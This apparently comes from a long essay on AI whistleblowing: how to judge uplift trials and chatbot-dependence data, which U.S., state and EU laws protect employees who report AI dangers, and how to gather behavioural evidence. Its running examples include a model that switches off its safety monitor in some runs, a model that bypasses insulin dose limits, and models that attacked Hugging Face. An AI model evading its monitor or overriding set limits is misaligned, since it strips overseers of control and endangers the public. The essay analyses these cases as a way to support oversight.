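The choice of task matters at least as much as how the result is read. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices with models of roughly the same generation, but on problems they could solve at a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. An employee who wants to warn about mid-2025 models can therefore cite an uplift of 4.16, and a manager who wants to reassure people can cite 0.79. Both figures come from careful work, but they measure performance on different tasks, and someone still has to decide which task is closer to the danger.

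Even a single trial with a stated limit can fail to settle whether a result counts as harm. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial of how well people could write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants without a model scored 25% on average and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio, or "uplift", of 2.53. Anthropic's analysis treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as an acceptable risk and 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to that limit to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. That caution was sensible, because each group had only eight to ten people, and the uplift would have been 2.86 if the group without a model had averaged 22%.

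By September 2026 Anthropic was assessing far stronger models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The company says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and it applies the protections as if Mythos 5.1 did. It also asked three chemistry experts to rate how much the model helped. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0 out of 4.

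Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not meet the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, agrees on the public evidence. But it objects that the decision relies heavily on the subjective judgements of what may be fewer than ten experts, and that no third party has checked it. An employee who disagreed with such a decision would be setting her judgement against the experts' and could not point to a score that proved her right.

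### Harm spread over many users

Some harms are spread so thinly that nobody can identify a particular victim. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes the disclosure by Christopher Wylie, who had worked with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, that the firm had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles and used them to target political advertisements according to people's psychology. Documents could prove the harvesting, but it is much harder to establish whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote, because that requires knowing how those people would have voted otherwise.

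The same difficulty arises with emotional dependence on chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users showed signs of distress, using categories the company had defined itself. About 0.15% of users in a given week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million people according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs*. A similar share showed signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania was 0.07%, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. That is 560,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed.

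These numbers are alarming, but many of the people in distress would have been in distress anyway. Showing that the product caused harm requires a baseline, an estimate of how the same people would have fared without it. Comparing heavy users with everyone else does not provide one. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Chatbots may crowd out friends, or people with few friends may turn to chatbots, and the two explanations call for quite different responses.

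A randomised trial separates them, because chance decides who gets which product. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. The researchers altered one model's internal workings to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

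The warm versions made people more attached. Sadness at the end of conversations averaged about 6 points higher out of 100 than with the cold versions, and it grew over the four weeks. People also felt about 10 points better understood by the warm versions. They found them 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

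This is good evidence that a design choice causes attachment, but weaker evidence of harm. Plenty of people are attached to things that do them no measurable good. Kirk and colleagues see an early sign of products that people keep wanting without getting what a human relationship would give them. That worry is reasonable, but it assumes a view about what people ought to get from a chatbot. Some questionnaires in this field also have a standard built in. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), which compares such questionnaires with young adults' own views of their dependence, quotes the item "I rely too much on AI chatbots". Two people with identical habits could answer it differently, depending on how much reliance they consider too much.

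The choice of comparison can also reverse the impression a result gives. In the British trial, sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, including the cold ones, so a company that only compared warm with cold would miss most of that growth. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

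An important effect can be too small for a trial to detect. Suppose a change to a chatbot raised the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning from 0.150% to 0.165% a week. Among 800 million users, that would mean 120,000 more people every week. A trial would need about 1.1 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance. The British trial was large by the standards of psychology, but at these rates it would have included about three such people. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a large enough experiment, perhaps by releasing a new version to some of them first. Its employees might be the only people who had seen the effect, and they would still have to persuade others that a difference of 0.015 percentage points was a harm.

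### Drugs and cars

One might object that none of this is specific to AI. Every drug has side effects and no car protects everyone in every crash, so someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Employees of drug and car companies still blow the whistle, and people don't dismiss their reports as mere opinion.

The objection is right that the judgement is unavoidable, but those industries settle much of it in advance. A drug company running a trial names the main outcome, or endpoint, before it sees the results. It might choose deaths within a year, compared with a placebo or the standard treatment. In a car safety test, the rules prescribe the speed, the barrier and the dummy, and limit the forces on the dummy's head. Regulators made value judgements when they set those limits, and people argued about them at the time. An engineer who finds that a new car exceeds a limit doesn't have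 to reopen the argument or prove that anybody will die. If her manager wants to sell the car anyway, she is in much the same position as WorldCom's accountant.

Even in the drug industry, agreed limits do not cover everything. If a company scientist suspects that a drug already on sale causes a few extra heart attacks among millions of elderly patients, she has the same trouble with baselines as someone at a chatbot company. The difference between the two industries is therefore one of degree, though a large one.

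AI researchers have adopted the methods of drug trials faster than they have agreed on how large an effect counts as harm. Hong and colleagues registered their endpoint beforehand, hid the group assignments from the assessors and followed the reporting guidelines that medical researchers use, but they note that there is no consensus on how much uplift for novices is meaningful. Until recently most companies had not published a trial. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven AI developers, and its *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial by Anthropic and none by the other six. There are several exact measures of discrimination but no general agreement on which one to use. It is also uncertain whether the questionnaires used to study emotional dependence measure it accurately.

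Agreeing on a limit is harder for AI because the models change quickly. A drug is the same molecule ten years after its trial, but developers had replaced the models that Hong and colleagues tested before most people had finished debating the results. A useful limit for AI would probably have to come with a test that developers repeat for every important new version, which is expensive if the test takes 153 people and eight weeks.

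Companies have written many of the limits themselves, and an employee can use those. If Opus 4 had scored 2.9 and Anthropic had released it without stricter safeguards, an employee could have reported that the company had exceeded its own threshold of 2.8, without having to show that anyone would be harmed. A threshold such as "significantly help" is much harder to use, because managers can always say that the help was not significant. Statutory thresholds are more precise, but California's is defined in deaths and dollars, so the employee would still have to argue that a test score points to losses on that scale.

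## When a danger breaks no law

Most whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal acts, so an employee may have no protection for reporting a result even if she can show that it is harmful by some sensible standard. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They asked the companies to promise not to punish people who raise concerns about risk, rather than asking legislators for a remedy. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

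Their examples ranged from entrenched inequality and misinformation to the loss of control over autonomous systems. The law already covered some of these dangers. A company whose hiring model rejects women may be breaking discrimination law even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to. A listed company that lies to investors about the safety of its models may be committing securities fraud, and SOX protects employees who report that. But the signatories' claim was strongest for the newest dangers, since no American statute specifically forbade a company to keep using a model that sometimes switches off its monitor.

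### Reports of illegal acts

Most of the companies that build leading models have their headquarters in California, where the general whistleblower law is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, the law protects an employee only if she has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The statute does not include dangers to the public, although some law firms' summaries do. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats this omission as one of the statute's main weaknesses.

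Within that limit, the law applies in every industry and to almost any kind of violation. If the tester whose model switched off its monitor had instead found her employer evading taxes, section 1102.5 would cover her report. To get the same protection for reporting the 3 shutdowns in 100 runs, she would need good grounds to think her managers were breaking some law by carrying on.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a harder case. A company's own tests show that a new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could get around, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold think a determined prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster,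 because some American criminal laws are very broad. But before any disaster, when an employee has to decide whether to speak, it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law.

A real example came later, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A person who broke into those systems on purpose would have committed a crime, but the main federal hacking statute generally requires intent, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. An employee who foresaw it would have struggled to name a law that the company was about to break. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee for warning the government.

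### Suchir Balaji and copyright

Sometimes a law plainly applies but courts have not yet decided what it forbids. Suchir Balaji, a researcher who had helped OpenAI gather training data, left the company in August 2024 and told the New York Times in October that OpenAI was breaking copyright law. He died the following month, before any court had ruled on whether a company may train a generative model on copyrighted work without permission.

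AI companies were known to train models on enormous amounts of copyrighted text. The dispute was about whether this was fair use, the rule in American law that permits some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Balaji went through all four in an essay on his website and concluded that none favoured ChatGPT. He put most weight on the market effect, arguing that chatbots compete with the sources they were trained on.

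The first rulings came in 2025 and did not agree:

- In February, a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. The tool was not generative.
- In June, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.
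- Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same court, ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had brought too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

None of these cases concerned OpenAI, and by the end of 2025 no federal appeals court had ruled on the question. Alsup's ruling went against Balaji's general conclusion, but Chhabria took Balaji's argument about markets seriously.

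Section 1102.5 can protect a person in this position even if she turns out to be wrong. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a California case in which an employee complained of a violation of equal pay law, having misunderstood what that law covers. The trial judge threw out the jury's verdict for the employee, but an appeals court reversed that decision because the section protects a reasonable belief that the employer broke the law. An OpenAI employee who took Balaji's argument to a government agency in 2024 would probably have met this test, given that federal judges went on to disagree about the same question. (Balaji himself had left the company and went to a newspaper, which is not on the section's list of recipients.)

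An employee is in a better position when the law is unsettled than when there is no law at all. Bullock and Arnold point out that courts can take years to settle how old rules apply to a new technology. The file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, and the Supreme Court did not rule on its successors until 2005. Throughout that period, an employee could reasonably have called those services illegal, but she could not reasonably say the same of a danger that no statute mentions.

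### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, narrows the gap. It creates new duties, and an employee can report a breach of them as a violation of law. It also lets some employees report a danger when the company has broken no rule.

The act applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million a year, have further duties. According to LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold as of January 2026. Companies often don't disclose these figures, so employees may know better than the public whether the act covers their employer.

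LawAI lists the main violations that an employee could report:

- A large developer does not follow its own published framework for managing catastrophic risk, or changes it materially without publishing a justification.
- A developer releases a new model without the required transparency report, or leaves out required information.
- A developer does not tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours.
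- A developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

Any employee can report these, because section 1102.5 covers all violations of state law. The first is probably the most useful, since it turns a company's promise into a legal duty. If a large developer's framework contained a limit like Anthropic's uplift figure of 2.8, releasing a model above it without the promised safeguards would break California law. If the figure appeared only in a system card or an internal memo, an employee's position would be weaker. However, a company can reduce its exposure by promising less, for example by replacing the number with a vague phrase.

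The ban on false statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. A California Assembly committee analysis lists this exception among the amendments to the bill. Another amendment added a requirement of actual harm for some kinds of critical safety incident. In the final act, a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or loss of property, and a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A further category, for models that deceive their developer, does not require harm. The attack on Hugging Face may therefore not have been a critical safety incident, unless it caused damage far beyond what the public accounts describe. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who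 is eligible for protection.

### How the act defines a catastrophic risk

An employee whose company has broken no rules must use the act's other route, which is open only to staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the legal publisher FindLaw, they need good grounds to think that the developer is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The definition of a catastrophic risk, also on FindLaw, has six elements.

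1. The risk is foreseeable and material. The act gives no probability.
2. It comes from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model. This includes internal deployment, and even a model that sits unused on a server.
3. The model would materially contribute to the harm. It need not be the only cause.
4. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Exactly 50 deaths would not be enough.
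5. The harm arises from a single incident.
6. In that incident the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

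The act also excludes lawful federal government activity, and information from a model if people can find it elsewhere in substantially similar form.

Because the law excludes public information, an employee would have to show that the model's help went beyond what is publicly available. She would need much the same comparison with the internet as the uplift trials made. She would also have to show that the help was "expert-level", which none of the trials measured directly.

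The list of conduct leaves out some serious dangers. When LawAI criticised an early draft of SB 53, it gave the example of a model that offers extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The final list still omits conventional explosives, and it also omits cyberattacks that a person directs. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example would therefore not qualify, for two reasons. A human attacker would be directing the model, and tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below the billion-dollar threshold.

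The billion-dollar threshold may also help whistleblowers less than it seems to. A model that could steal $2 billion from banks without human supervision would pose a catastrophic risk, but an employee can report it by this route only if it also endangers public health or safety. A company could argue that a large theft endangers neither.

The tester's model fits the sixth element fairly well, since switching off a monitor looks like evading the developer's control. The fourth element is harder for her to meet, because she has to describe how 3 shutdowns in 100 runs could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and that depends on which systems the model can affect. Her case is weak if the model only tidies the company's code, but much stronger if it also writes software for hospitals or power stations, though she may not know that it does.

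### Eight expected deaths

Suppose an employee estimates that a model has a 2% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing an industrial accident that kills 400 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 400 = 8. Whether she can report this depends on how a court reads the definition.

On one reading, the threshold applies to the size of the event. An accident that kills 400 people far exceeds the threshold of 50, so the only remaining question is whether a 2% chance makes the risk "foreseeable and material". On the other reading, the threshold applies to the expected loss, which is 8 deaths (2% of 400), well below 50. At a probability of 2%, the accident would have to kill more than 2,500 people to qualify.

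The wording favours the first reading. The act refers to deaths "arising from a single incident", and an incident kills an actual number of people, not an expected number. The definition also addresses probability separately, in words that would be nearly redundant if the threshold already took it into account. But this reading also has a drawback for whistleblowers. If an event had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, the expected loss would be 8,000 deaths, yet a company could say that a one-in-a-million risk is not material.

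Courts could avoid both odd results by letting the size of an event affect how likely it has to be. Under American securities law, a company deciding whether a possible future event is material to investors already weighs the event's probability against its magnitude, a test the Supreme Court adopted in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). A California court interpreting SB 53 would not have to follow that case, but the test would be a sensible model. Under it, a 2% chance of 400 deaths would probably count as material, because people generally take that level of risk seriously when so many lives are at stake.

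The employee also has to defend her 2% estimate, when another expert might say 0.1%. It may also be unclear what period the estimate covers, which matters because a 2% chance each year becomes nearly 6% over three years (1 − 0.98³). LawAI worries that potential whistleblowers will keep quiet because the threshold is so difficult to calculate. The reasonable-cause test should help, because she does not have to prove that her estimate is correct, but that may not do much to reassure an employee deciding whether to risk her job.

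### Two hundred separate deaths

Suppose a model controls insulin pumps in patients' homes. Its developer has set a maximum dose, but the model occasionally bypasses the limit and kills the patient. An employee calculates that this will happen 200 times in the coming year, each time in a different home.

The expected number of deaths is 25 times as high as in the industrial case, and the danger is much more certain. But each incident kills one person, so on the ordinary reading the danger is not a catastrophic risk. She could argue that one defect makes all the deaths a single incident. That argument would be more plausible if a faulty update killed 200 people in one night than if they died over a year. The outcome would be uncertain, as a similar question in insurance law suggests. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, juries considering differently worded policies disagreed about whether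 the destruction of the World Trade Center was one occurrence or two.

A loss of control that kills even one person is a critical safety incident, which the company must report within 15 days. If it doesn't, any employee can report that violation. An employee may therefore have no protection under SB 53 for warning that 200 people will die, but she will have it once one of them has died and the company has failed to report the death on time. If the company reports on time but leaves the model running, she may have nothing further to report under the act.

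The single-incident test also excludes most harms spread thinly over many users. If a change to a chatbot caused 120,000 more people a week to show signs of suicidal planning, there would be no single incident, and the chatbot would probably not be doing any of the three listed things.

### Wider tests in other laws

Illinois and New York have whistleblower laws that cover dangers in any industry. LawAI says the Illinois statute protects an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". New York's law uses nearly the same phrase for dangers to public health or safety. Until 2022 it required both a violation and a danger, but now either is enough. Both laws go beyond legal violations, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state whose law does. Neither state sets a minimum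 number of deaths or requires the harm to come from a single incident, and LawAI reads New York's law as covering significant harm to even one person.

| Law | Violations covered | Dangers covered without a violation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California § 1102.5 | Federal, state and local | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | Breaches of the act itself | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
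| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Federal and state | Substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | In force |
| New York Labor Law § 740 | Federal, state and local | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal only | Failure to respond appropriately to a danger; security lapses | Bill, not enacted |
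| EU Whistleblower Directive | The AI Act and other listed EU laws | Conduct that defeats the purpose of those laws | In force; covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. The Senate committee that explained the phrase in 1978 said that an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate deserves protection, unlike an official who complains that the Environmental Protection Agency does too little for the environment. When a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 on the dismissal of the chief of the US Park Police, it considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how bad it would be.

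Both invented cases would have a good chance under this test. The OpenAI employees' warning that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests probably would too, because it resembles the engineer's complaint about the cooling system. Jacob Coxon's forecast that humanity will more likely than not lose control to AI is much closer to the complaint about the agency, even if it is well founded.

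The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties, would extend a version of the test to private AI employees across the country. The bill covers violations of federal law connected with AI, and any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers security failures that could allow someone to steal a state-of-the-art system. The bill is far wider than SB 53 on security failures, because it applies even if nobody has stolen a system or used it to hurt anyone.

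The bill's weak point is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, their analysis for the advocacy group AIWI, argues that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, that nobody knows what "appropriately" means, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

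The first objection is somewhat overstated. The bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that a violation has occurred, so the tester need not prove either part. But even a reasonable belief about the company's response may require knowledge that she lacks. The company could point to its second monitor, and only the manager knows that it is off where most of the jobs run. If the tester finds the danger on Monday and tells her supervisor on Tuesday, the company could also argue that her first warning had no protection, because it had not yet failed to respond.

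The disputed words have some advantages, since they exclude complaints about dangers that a company is already handling well and give managers a reason to act on a warning. But the law for federal employees has worked without them for decades, and a company with a good response can describe it to the investigators.

Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. As written, it would not protect a report that a company had broken SB 53 unless the conduct also broke federal law or amounted to a failure to respond to a danger. Section 1102.5 would protect such a report in California, but someone working for the same company in another state might have to rely on that state's law.

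Congress has not passed the bill. Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), lists no action after the bill's introduction on 15 May 2025, when the Senate sent it to committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence act, which Congress had not passed by early December. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft from 2026, has its own whistleblower section, but Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal.

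Congress could also shrink the gap by making more dangers illegal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. If it became law, an employee in California could report a model that fell short of those standards as an ordinary legal violation under section 1102.5.

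EU law already works largely this way. The Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of listed EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. If a company knows of such a risk and ignores it, the danger is evidence of a violation. The directive also covers conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. An employee in the EU does not need to count deaths or identify a single incident. She may still have to argue about whether the risk is systemic and whether the company has done enough to reduce it, which is much like arguing about what response is appropriate.

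### How wide the law should be

One argument for a narrow definition is that many AI researchers hold strong views about dangers that may never arrive. If any sincere fear counted as a protected disclosure, a company could find it hard to dismiss an underperforming researcher who had once predicted a catastrophe. Officials might also receive hundreds of forecasts and miss a report that a monitor is switched off. A numerical threshold gives everyone some idea of which dangers qualify.

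Trade secrets are the other main concern. LawAI, which favours wider protection, accepts that a law covering every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a competitor's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help other people reproduce it. Federal law gives immunity for confidentially disclosing a trade secret to an official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so someone who reports a lawful danger may not qualify.

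These are good reasons for limits, but they do not justify the particular limits in SB 53. LawAI would protect trade secrets by restricting who may receive a report, for example to a government office that can keep it secure. That protection works equally well whether the danger threatens 10 people or 10,000. The word "specific" already excludes vague speculation, and the employee must also have reasonable grounds. A threshold of 50 deaths is more likely to exclude a careful tester who foresees 20 than someone making a wild prediction, because wild predictions tend to involve a great many deaths.

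Illinois and New York also apply the wider test to every employer, including those with valuable secrets. If the test led to many speculative reports, courts and agencies in those states would see them first.

A wider definition would not by itself make anyone act on a report. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change course, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Even if the tester convinces the Attorney General that her employer's model is dangerous, the company may be free to keep using the model, though it may be barred from firing her.

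## What a model's behaviour can prove

An employee whose report qualifies for protection still has to convince somebody, and often her best evidence is a record of what the model did. Behavioural evidence is a model's outputs or actions, offered as proof of a claim about the model or its maker. The same output can be conclusive for one claim and almost worthless for another, so she needs to know which of these she is making:

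1. The model can do X.
2. The model does X often.
3. The company built the model in a certain way.
4. The company knew.

One genuine output is enough to prove that a model can do something. If the tester has a complete record of a single run in which the model switched off its monitor, her managers can no longer say that it is unable to. Proving that a model can't do something is much harder, because a hundred runs in which it left the monitor on may only mean that nobody created the right conditions.

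To show that a model does something often, she also has to count the runs in which nothing happened. Her 3 shutdowns in 100 runs are a good start, but with so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5% (the 95% confidence interval). Even if it is exactly 3%, another 100 runs would have about a 5% chance of producing no shutdowns.

A model's outputs reveal much less about how a company built it than about what it does. Suppose a lender's model turns down nearly everyone from one district. The developer may have given it the applicants' addresses, the developer may have trained it on the decisions of prejudiced staff, or the model may rely on income, which is low there. All three would produce much the same refusals. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, point out that many explanations can fit the same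 outputs when only some of them would make the company liable. An outsider can rule out some explanations by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the address. If the answers differ consistently, the model uses the address, but the test doesn't show that the developer intended it to.

A model's outputs are very weak evidence of what the company knew. A harmful answer that a user receives in December does not show what an executive had read in June. Very common failures are a partial exception. If a model fails 30% of the time on an ordinary request, a company that tried the request 20 times had a 99.9% chance of seeing a failure, so either it knew or it had barely tested. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 98% chance that 20 tries would produce no failures. An employee who wants to prove what the company knew usually needs e-mails, test reports or minutes, such as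 the messages in which OpenAI's staff warned executives about monitoring.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the Volkswagen emissions case, outsiders measured the behaviour, and the company's software and records later showed the intent. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, put measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The two Volkswagens met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the roads.

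The researchers did not accuse Volkswagen of cheating, and their measurements could not have proved it. For more than a year the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested some of the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. In September 2015, with regulators refusing to approve its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained software that recognised an official test, partly from the steering wheel's position. The software ran the full emission controls only during the test. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017. The agreed statement of facts describes how supervisors had backed the software from 2006 onwards and how employees later destroyed documents.

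Somebody had to write Volkswagen's test-recognising software, so finding it nearly proved intent. The same inference does not hold for AI, because a trained model can behave better in tests than in ordinary use even if nobody programmed or wanted it to. An investigator who found such a pattern would still have to establish whether the developer knew about it.

### Making an output usable

A screenshot of a shocking answer is weak evidence because anyone can edit it, and even an unedited one omits most of what produced the answer. Another person has to be able to repeat the test, or at least reconstruct what happened, so the employee should record six things.

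1. The model version, by its exact identifier rather than the product's name, and the date.
2. The system prompt, meaning the instructions that a company gives the model before the user's first message. If it told the model to finish the job whatever got in the way, switching off the monitor looks more like obedience than evasion.
3. The settings. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and software then picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely words. If a word has a 1% chance against a single alternative at the standard temperature of 1, halving the temperature cuts its chance to about 1 in 10,000. A failure that begins with that word might never appear in a test that differs only in this setting. She should also note which tools and permissions the model had.
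4. The full transcript, including every command the model issued and every result it got back. A line that reads like a threat may come from a story that the user asked for. For actions, the computer's own logs are better evidence than the model's description, because models sometimes describe things they never did.
5. The number of attempts, including the ones she abandoned. Suppose she tried 40 prompts, ran each one 100 times, and reports only a prompt that gave 3 shutdowns. If the true rate was 1% for every prompt, chance alone would produce 3 or more shutdowns for about three of the 40.
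6. The elicitation. If the model switched off its monitor only after she had spent two days searching for a prompt that would make it do so, she has shown what it can do, but very little about what it does for colleagues who ask it to fix a bug. Heavy elicitation is still relevant if the worry is misuse, since an attacker might try just as hard.

An identifier for each run is useful too, because an investigator with the power to demand documents can then ask for the company's own copy and compare the two.

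### Failures that happen once in a thousand tries

Rare failures can set honest people against each other. Suppose an employee runs a model 1,000 times and sees it fail once, and suppose that 1 in 1,000 is also the true rate. If an investigator makes n independent tries, the chance that none of them fails is

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.999ⁿ

For 100 tries, 0.999ⁿ is 0.905, so the investigator would see no failures about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the investigator needs enough tries to bring 0.999ⁿ down to 0.05, which is n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000.

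A clean result also doesn't rule out a low failure rate. A model that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tries without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Zero failures in 300 tries is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1%, ten times the rate the employee reported. As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean result is 3 divided by the number of tries.

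| Tries | Chance of seeing no failure if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Highest rate that zero failures leaves open (95% limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 300 | 74% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

The employee's figure is also rough. One failure in 1,000 tries is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. At a company that gives the model a million jobs a day, that range means anywhere from about 25 to more than 5,000 failures a day.

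She can make the investigator's work far easier by finding out when the failure happens. Suppose the monitor blocks one of the model's commands in 1 job out of 500, and the model switches the monitor off in half of those jobs and never otherwise. The overall rate is then 1 in 1,000, so an investigator who assigns ordinary jobs needs about 3,000 of them to be reasonably sure of seeing the failure. An investigator who recreates the blocked command has a 97% chance of seeing the model switch the monitor off within five tries. The transcript of a single failure may point to the trigger, since it records what happened just before.

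### Shane Jones's images

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, made a complaint that other people could check. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool that makes images from written prompts. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, quotes his main example, which was that the tool sometimes added a sexualised image of a woman when given only the words "car accident".

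The news channel CNBC tried the tool and got similar images, as Windows Central reports. Nobody had to trust Jones or obtain Microsoft's records to confirm the tool could do this. His evidence about frequency was weaker. According to WHDH, a Boston television station, he said "systemic issues" caused the tool to produce such images frequently, but in his letter to the FTC he wrote only that they appeared in "some of the pictures". A count, such as 14 out of 200 images on a given date, would have let the FTC check whether later versions were better.

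Jones also told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's users would not get the same harmful images, even though ChatGPT used the same underlying model, OpenAI's DALL-E 3. He attributed this to the different safeguards the two companies had added. The comparison is useful because a shared model makes it more likely that the safeguards explain the difference. It is not conclusive, because the products may have differed in other ways, such as in how they reworded a user's prompt before passing it to the model.

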